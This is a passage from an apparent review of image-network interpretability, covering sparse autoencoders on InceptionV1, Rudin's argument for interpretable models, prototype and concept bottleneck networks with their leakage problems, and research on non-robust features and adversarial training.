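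Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The directions are constrained to length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the strengths. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at each position.

In the grass example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations (1, 1) from the directions for stripes and a wheel, each at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also learn a separate direction for grass, (0.71, 0.71), and use it alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the direction for grass because its penalty is smaller.

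In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied this method to the five early layers that Olah's team had studied unit by unit. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others show background. Training used 5 billion samples in total. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as their layers had units, and the two deepest layers had the largest dictionaries.

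Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the units of mixed3b. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no unit existed, filling several gaps in the family. The curve detectors are probably the most closely studied units in the network, yet examining units one at a time had not revealed the extra detectors.

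Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. To test whether the third was an artefact of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. The double-curve feature grew weaker and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as expected if the unit combines two separate detectors. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise one unit in an earlier layer. It split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

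These results are examples, and Gorton did not try to measure how often units split cleanly. In layers mixed3a and mixed3b, the autoencoders also covered only one of the parallel branches in which InceptionV1 applies filters of different sizes. Later autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across several branches. Even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, and many of these were curve detectors.

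### Results since 2025

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this work to five deeper layers of the same network, mixed4a to mixed4e. Instead of using the penalty, these autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. Many features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which mixed4b features for animals facing left and right fed a mixed4c feature for animal faces. This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found between single units, but the evidence again consists of chosen examples.

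Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to transformers such as DINOv2. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied features from a sparse autoencoder variant in DINOv3, a family that includes both transformers and convolutional networks. They say that applications to vision models are still limited compared with language models.

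They also show that even with a dictionary, it is still hard to work out what each feature means. Researchers usually collect the images that activate a feature above some threshold. In a simulation with artificial data, small changes to the threshold altered the selected sample more than the same changes did under a method that gives extra weight to strong responses without a sharp cut-off. A feature can therefore seem to change meaning when only the threshold has changed.

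### Instability, size and artefacts

A trained network's units are fixed, but the dictionary learned from its activations depends on the dictionary's own training run. Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, and many different dictionaries can rebuild the activations almost equally well. One run may learn a single feature for dogs where another learns several for different breeds. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues found that training on similar data could produce sharply different dictionaries for vision models. They made the dictionaries much more stable by requiring each direction to be a mixture of real activations.

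Another remedy is to train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. Instability weakens the claim that a particular dictionary lists the network's own parts. It doesn't show that the features are false, since two people can divide a landscape into regions differently and both be accurate.

Dictionaries also give researchers far more to interpret. The five layers in Bozoukov's study have 2,896 units, and their dictionaries have 16 times as many features. The total of 46,336 features is more than four times the number of units in all of InceptionV1. Defenders can reply that only 32 features are active at any position, so an explanation of one response stays short. Some features never become active, and Bozoukov mentions a language-model autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features did. To reduce this problem, Bozoukov tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's.

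The sparsity penalty can create misleading features. Suppose the layer in the earlier example represents only stripes and wheels, and the two often appear together because many of the photographs show striped racing cars. The penalty is still $1.41\lambda$ for one combined feature and $2\lambda$ for two separate ones, so the autoencoder may learn a "striped wheel" feature even if the network handles stripes and wheels separately.

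The penalty distorts strengths as well. If a single feature has true strength $a$, the autoencoder minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Every feature comes out too weak, and those with a strength below $\lambda/2$ drop to zero. A fixed limit such as Bozoukov's avoids this shrinkage, but it keeps 32 features active at every position, whether the position shows a crowded street or plain sky.

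Gorton's double-curve test partly answers such worries. When Gorton varied the penalty, the feature under suspicion faded while the simpler ones grew. But the activations don't determine which value of $\lambda$ is right, and a researcher who expects simple features may be inclined to choose the value that produces them.

Random baselines matter for sparse autoencoders as well as for units. Sparse autoencoders find features even in language models with random weights, and common overall scores often fail to distinguish these from features that a trained model has learned. Finding readable features is therefore not enough to show that the network learned them.

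### Whether superposition was the right explanation

Cammarata, who helped to establish this view, has also made the most direct challenge to it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his informal essay of October 2026, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He and Olah had worked on a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into units for dogs, and they took it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

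According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata thinks the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. If so, the unit seemed polysemantic only because people described it by naming objects.

Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1 to its design. In the original network, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata added later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99-100% of them were. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. It is plausible that design affects interpretability, since adding batch normalisation to AlexNet also did so, although it made units harder to name.

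This is the most important recent result for convolutional networks in this dispute, but it comes from one network and depends on a person judging what is easy to interpret. It also doesn't explain why Gorton found curve detectors at orientations that no unit covers. Both findings may be right, because features can lie between units without being packed together arbitrarily.

Other researchers object mainly to the essay's broader claims about language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

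Several studies of transformer language models have nevertheless found single units more useful than the case for dictionaries suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most units had one main role, though some were polysemantic.

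*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a model's units and what those units contribute to its output. One unit was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, the unit made the model more likely to write "John". Units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled. A unit in a convolutional network could likewise respond to several things but have a single effect on later layers. Its top-activating images would not reveal that effect.

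## The view that meaning must be built in during training

Researchers who study single units and those who study directions disagree about where meaning lies, but both try to interpret networks after training. Other researchers think this is too late. They argue that a network trained only for accuracy can't be expected to be readable, and that developers should replace it with one designed to be. Two later findings help their case. Tests with people found that larger networks are no easier to read, and theorems limit what feature visualisation can guarantee.

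### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in general terms in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model built afterwards to imitate the black box.

Rudin's first premise is that such an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even a model that gives the same answers may reach them differently. ProPublica built a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because this model used race, ProPublica concluded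 that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race.

Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

This premise is stronger against models that imitate a whole network than against research on individual units. Cammarata and colleagues' account of ten curve detectors was not meant to replace InceptionV1, and it can be accurate about those units while leaving out the rest. The objection to such work is that it covers too little of the network to justify a particular decision.

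The second premise is that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin's general argument is that limited data usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of models probably includes a readable one. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* fits part of this argument, because it produced equally accurate networks with very different numbers of nameable units, but it doesn't show that a fully readable network exists or that training can find it. Most of Rudin's evidence also comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. A single pixel means almost nothing, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

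The third premise concerns the stakes. A company that sells a flawed model may lose little, while a patient or prisoner suffers the consequences. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment, not the disease. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts image classification on the internet as a low-stakes use, so the argument applies more to a hospital's network than to a photo app's. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, but considers a serious mistake worse.

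### Training each filter to detect one part

The most direct way to build in meaning is to change what training rewards. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a term to the training error that rewards each filter near the output for responding to a single part of a single kind of object, such as a cat's head. This method does not require labels for the parts.

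The method compares a filter's feature map, which has $n \times n$ positions, with a set of templates. There is one template for each position $\mu$ where the part might be, and its value at position $(i,j)$ is

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\; -1\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from $(i,j)$ to $\mu$, $\tau$ is a small constant and $\beta$ is 4. In a 14×14 map, the template is $\tau$ at the peak, $0.43\tau$ two steps away, $-0.14\tau$ four steps away and $-\tau$ from seven steps onwards. Another template, for images that don't contain the part, is $-\tau$ everywhere.

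To measure the match, the method multiplies the map by the template position by position and adds up the products. A map with a single activation of 5 at the peak scores $5\tau$. If the filter also has an activation of 5 ten steps away, the two cancel and the score is 0. The added term is

$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X; T)$$

where $MI$ is the mutual information between the filter's maps $X$ and the templates $T$, meaning how much a map reveals about which template applies. The loss is low when the filter is active in one compact spot on images of one category and inactive on the others. The network also multiplies each map by its best-fitting template and sets negative values to zero, which removes activations far from the peak.

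Zhang and colleagues loaded ImageNet weights into the lower layers, added one new layer on top, and applied the loss to the last two convolutional layers. They then measured how often the region where a filter activated most strongly overlapped sufficiently with its best-matching labelled part. The table compares their networks, each of which recognised one kind of animal, with ordinary networks that started from the same ImageNet weights.

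| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | With the filter loss | Accuracy, ordinary | With the filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40% | 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66% | 95.39% |

VGG-16 made more than three times as many errors, although the drop in accuracy looks small. On tasks with several kinds of animal, however, the filter loss improved accuracy, from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 on six animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made the later stages easier.

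Part of the gain in interpretability may come from the masking and not from what the filters learned, because the team measured the maps after removing activations far from the peak. The measurement also covered only the strongest 0.5% of activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, criticise other methods for this restriction and say they aim to make most of a filter's activations explainable. They also acknowledge that a filter may settle on a part with no name, such as the joint between two parts, and that the loss assumes one target object per image. The 2017 experiments left out ResNets because their shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters.

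### Comparing an image with stored examples

A prototype network shows the user examples instead of names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop and uses as her main example of an interpretable image network. Its explanations have the form "this bird's head looks like the head in that training photograph".

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, such as a ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1×1 filters. For each image, these layers produce a list of activations at each of 7×7 positions. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, and each prototype is a list of the same length. It compares prototype $p_j$ with the list $z$ at every position and keeps the highest similarity:

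$$s_j = \max_z \, \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. For each class, a final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds the results. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 when compared with a stored head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 when compared with a stored wing.

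Training has three stages.

1. The developers train the filters and prototypes together. Besides classification errors, the training error penalises an image if none of its patches is close to a prototype of its own class, or if some patch is close to a prototype of another class.
2. They replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that users can see what it stands for.
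3. They adjust the final layer, pushing the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero. The network then relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

This differs from collecting the top-activating images of an ordinary unit because the network uses the stored patches to compute its answer. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on cropped photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.0% with ResNet-152, the largest loss among six networks, but rose from 75.1% to 78.0% with VGG-19. Three ProtoPNets together reached 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. But with ten prototypes per species in each, the combined network can have up to 6,000 for a user to consider.

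The main criticism is that two patches can be similar to the network without looking similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added invisible noise to photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. The network still identified the right species, but it scored the bird's stomach as very similar to a stored image patch of a head.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested a more common situation, in which the training photographs come from different sources. They saved the images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained new ProtoPNets. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, which looks almost the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks relied on traces of compression, and the displayed patches did not show this. A hospital that collects scans from several machines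 could face the same problem.

Ordinary networks are also sensitive to such noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered images, but it became less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead applies a separate method to explain the prototypes after training. This may help users, but it brings back the kind of post-hoc explanation that ProtoPNet was meant to avoid.

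### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built two such models. One used a pretrained ResNet-18 to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The other used a pretrained Inception network to identify birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They fine-tuned both networks on images labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer.

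The two steps can be trained separately or jointly. Joint training minimises

$$L = L_Y\big(f(\hat c),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(\hat c_j,\, c_j\big)$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the predicted value of concept $j$, $c_j$ is its label, $f$ predicts the answer from the concepts, and $y$ is the correct answer. A large $\lambda$ keeps the concepts close to their labels, while a small one lets the network alter them to improve the final answer.

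On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the two steps separately raised the error rate on the birds to 24.0%. Koh and colleagues also looked for the same concepts in the ordinary networks by fitting directions after training, much as TCAV does. These directions mispredicted 9.3% of the bird attributes, while the bottleneck models mispredicted about 3%. This is good evidence for training the network on concepts when developers know in advance which ones they need.

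Users can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per X-ray with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with a small $\lambda$, whose concepts no longer closely matched their labels.

The drawback is that the training images need concept labels, but Koh and colleagues argue that these labels can reduce the number of images needed. On the X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it.

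### Bottlenecks on pretrained filters

Most users of a pretrained network have no concept labels for their own images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore left the pretrained filters unchanged and added the bottleneck on top. For each concept, they used 50 pairs of images from another dataset to find a direction $v_i$, as in TCAV. The concept's score for image $x$ is

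$$c_i(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations near the end of the network. A sparse linear layer, a type that developers also use for debugging, then predicts the class from these scores.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. With eight dermatological concepts for images of skin lesions, a standard accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that uses all the activations directly. This raised accuracy to 68.0%, but the extra 16 points came from activations that were not tied to named concepts. They found that the second predictor mostly corrected mistakes, though it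 could dominate when the concepts are inadequate. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the second predictor as improving performance but reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

Other versions need no labelled examples. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each image fits a written concept. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced a label-free method in 2023 that also uses a language model to generate the concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar method for chest X-rays. GPT-4o generates concepts, and a filter removes any that are too long, nearly duplicate another concept or a class name, or match no training image well. A medical version of CLIP then scores every image for the remaining concepts. However, these scores are unreliable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*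 (2026) describes CLIP's labels as noisy, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP weaker on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a melanoma.

More seriously, some of these bottlenecks don't restrict the network at all. Suppose that "wings" is the sum of two units' activations, $u_1 + u_2$, and "beak" is their difference, $u_1 - u_2$. A final layer that adds the two concepts gets $2u_1$, which it could have taken directly from the first unit. In general, if the concept scores are $W_c\,\phi(x)$ and the final layer multiplies them by $W_f$, the result is

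$$W_f W_c\, \phi(x) = W \phi(x)$$

A linear concept bottleneck is an ordinary linear classifier, and with enough varied concepts, their names hardly affect its accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed that linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

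Tapli and colleagues fixed the problem by putting a ReLU between two layers that predict the concepts. Using random words as concepts then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts mattered again. With sensible concepts, the repaired bottleneck on ResNet-50 reached 82.27%, compared with 91.30% for a linear classifier without a bottleneck. Also training the final layer to imitate that classifier raised accuracy to 85.47%, and taking the concept scores from a different image-text model raised it to 90.12%. A bottleneck can therefore lower accuracy by as little as about one percentage point, at least on this task. But Tapli and colleagues warn that these models still need checking for information that passes through the concepts unnoticed.

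### Leakage

Concept scores can carry such information even when every concept is correct. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. The user sees only that the bird has black wings. Researchers call this leakage and measure it for each concept as

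$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is the amount of information a concept gives about the class $y$, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. The result is above zero when the predicted concept gives more information about the class than its label would. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, in which one concept's score contains extra information about another.

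A simple remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three such "hard" bottlenecks with three "soft" ones that keep richer scores, all built on ResNet-50.

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |
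| Pascal-Part | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |

The hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage. On the bird data, they also lost almost no accuracy, which supports Rudin's second premise. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier given the correct value of every concept reached about 12% accuracy. The soft bottlenecks must therefore have got most of their 71–75% from information that the concept labels don't contain, so their apparent lack of a trade-off depended on this leakage.

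A low leakage score isn't enough either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, versus 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### What remains unexplained underneath

All these designs make the last steps of the computation readable. The earlier steps still use thousands of ordinary filters, often inherited from ImageNet, so a doctor who knows that a network found a bone spur still doesn't know how it found one. If the network that used the word "portable" had a bottleneck, it could use the same word to predict a named symptom, and the doctor would see a plausible medical reason.

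Experiments suggest that this danger is real. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the same X-ray and bird tasks as Koh and colleagues and showed that a network can predict concepts accurately without relying only on the features that define them. The bird data make this easy because all training images of a species have the same concept labels. A network can recognise the species from anything in the picture and reproduce that species' labels. When Alshami and colleagues tested networks on artificial images of birds with one attribute changed, the networks detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than chance.

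Alshami and colleagues also checked where the evidence for each concept lay. On the birds, 26–40% of the positive values in Grad-CAM maps fell inside the labelled part. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller, only 6–7% did. With Guided Grad-CAM, the share on the birds was 53–68%, but that method failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

Bottlenecks can still reduce a network's reliance on irrelevant features. Koh and colleagues trained networks on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then changed the backgrounds for testing. The joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2% of the images, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary network. Both error rates are high, and the bottleneck model mispredicted about 7% of the concepts, more than twice its error rate on ordinary photographs.

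Defenders can reply that a radiologist can check the X-ray for a bone spur and correct the network if it is wrong, without understanding its filters. This is a good answer for a single decision that an expert has time to check, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the same network will recognise bone spurs on images from a new scanner.

Some recent designs use the methods of the previous view to choose the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) extracts them from the pretrained network, so developers need not guess which concepts it represents. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts more than 40 frozen classifiers into concept bottleneck models without concept labels or CLIP. The resulting models outperformed bottlenecks that rely on CLIP and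 labelled training images. Other designs use the features of sparse autoencoders as concepts.

It is still unclear how readable the discovered concepts are. Alshami and colleagues tested five designs, and all five scored as highly polysemantic on a measure based on written descriptions of image regions. On a new measure based on visual similarity, the same designs' concepts scored as mostly having a single meaning. They prefer the new measure because it agrees with earlier user studies, but they devised it after the older one had conflicted with those studies, so the agreement is weak evidence that the new measure is right.

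## The view that much of what networks use has no human meaning

A concept bottleneck still leaves thousands of ordinary filters in the layers below its named concepts. The most sceptical researchers doubt that any method will let people put into words much of what such filters detect. Some argue that images contain useful patterns that people can't see, and others that a trained network is too complicated for any short description.

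### Useful patterns that people can't see

In their 2013 paper comparing single units with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues also described adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers regarded these as faults, caused for instance by too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the changes affect patterns that help to predict the label.

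They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a task with two classes, the label $y$ is 1 for one class and -1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the most harmful small change $\delta$ to every image:

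$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Suppose $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.3 for some feature, and a tiny change to the pixels can move $f$ by 0.5. The worst-case average is then -0.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust. Features that add up faint differences over thousands of pixels are easy to move this way, because changes of one brightness level per pixel also add up. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the error.

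Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and changed its pixels slightly until a trained ResNet-50 classified it as a cat. They labelled the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network only on such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet animals |
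|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, what people see in the training images is unrelated to the label, though Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations also add a little robust information, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The result in the last row is more striking. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will get dogs wrong in the test. The network still classified far more photographs correctly than it would have by chance, so it must have learned mostly from the alterations.

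The result also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59% accuracy in classifying tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% in detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the size of the effect at the resolution doctors use is uncertain.

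### Whether this rules out faithful explanations

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, any explanation that people find meaningful must leave those patterns out, so it can't be faithful to the network. Similarly, when researchers add constraints to feature visualisation to make the synthesised images look natural, the constraints hide features that the network uses. Like Rudin, they conclude that developers have to change the training itself.

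This argument works well against explanations that consist of pictures, but less well against explanations in words, because people can name things they can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks relied on traces of JPEG compression that were invisible in the displayed patches, yet "traces of compression" describes them clearly. A non-robust feature is defined only by how far small pixel changes can move it, which doesn't rule out people learning to detect or describe it.

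Some adversarial examples don't involve predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested altered images on four more networks, trained in the same way but from different random starting weights. Very small alterations often fooled only the original network, while larger ones mostly changed patterns that all the networks used. When the team made images to fool only one network, slight random cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the correct answer for about 86% of them. A strange response may therefore come from a quirk of one network's weights rather than a hidden pattern in the images.

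Non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small changes, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. The team argues that fine detail misled the ordinary network on that 4.3%, since removing the detail corrected 31.8% of these errors. But when they transplanted the detail onto other photographs, the network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

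If this interpretation is right, the detail matters only in combination with the rest of the picture, and there is no separate pattern to name. However, the team had selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so almost any change could have corrected some of them. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group and added a similar number of new ones, so many may have been borderline cases.

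### Unfamiliar patterns or overlapping familiar ones

Superposition offers an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't require unfamiliar patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can activate many familiar features faintly and let their interference add up. If 500 features each have a strength of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.02 with the direction for "cat", they add

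$$500 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 1$$

to it. The change to the image looks like noise because the 500 features have nothing else in common.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks with 100 possible features and 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, which suggests less overlap. Images altered by the stronger of two attacks activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as unaltered images did. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that the network drops features that an attack can easily flip, because they raise the error during training and interfere heavily with others.

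The evidence from real networks is indirect, because nobody can yet vary superposition in them and observe the effect. Cammarata's doubts about superposition in InceptionV1 weaken the case further. Gorton and Lewis say that their account also covers the mislabelled training sets, since the alterations would contain mixtures of useful features, but their experiments don't test this. The question matters because a better dictionary could help people understand the patterns networks use only if those patterns are mixtures of familiar features.

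### Training networks to ignore small changes

Adversarial training is the usual way to discourage non-robust features. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the training error and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

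The resulting features look more sensible to people. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) approximately recovered an image from a robust network's activations, and could visualise and manipulate its features directly. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, the heat map of a robust network concentrated on the anatomy around a kidney and stayed there when the image changed slightly. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise. This shows that training can make features easier to recognise, but it doesn't establish that people can predict how the robust network's units will respond.

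Robust networks are less accurate on undistorted images. In the *Natural Jammers* comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on ImageNet, while robust versions scored 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% at $\epsilon$ = 0.5, 1 and 3. On Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.6% and the robust one 76.1%. But when they distorted the test images with blur, noise or compression, the robust network scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. Robust networks had this advantage on four of the five medical datasets, so a hospital that expects its images to vary might accept lower accuracy on familiar ones.

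### Artefacts or real properties

People may be able to learn what some non-robust features are, much as radiologists learn to see things that patients can't. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines whether such features are artefacts or useful patterns in the world. It accepts that they are more than noise in one training set, because they help classify new images. People may miss them because their eyesight is too coarse, or because the mind can't grasp fine detail spread across a whole picture.

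The same paper discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did well above chance on most images. Choosing from a list is easier than describing a pattern, but the result suggests that people can see some of what the networks respond to.

Tests on altered data can't establish whether the patterns are real. The accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' networks trained only on non-robust features usually fell to just above chance on distorted images. A network could fail in this way because it relied on an artefact of how a hospital produced its images, or because it relied on a real sign of disease too faint to survive blurring. Tracing a particular pattern to its cause would show which it was. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2025 that interpretability can do something similar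 in biology, where models predict DNA and protein data from patterns that people find hard to understand.

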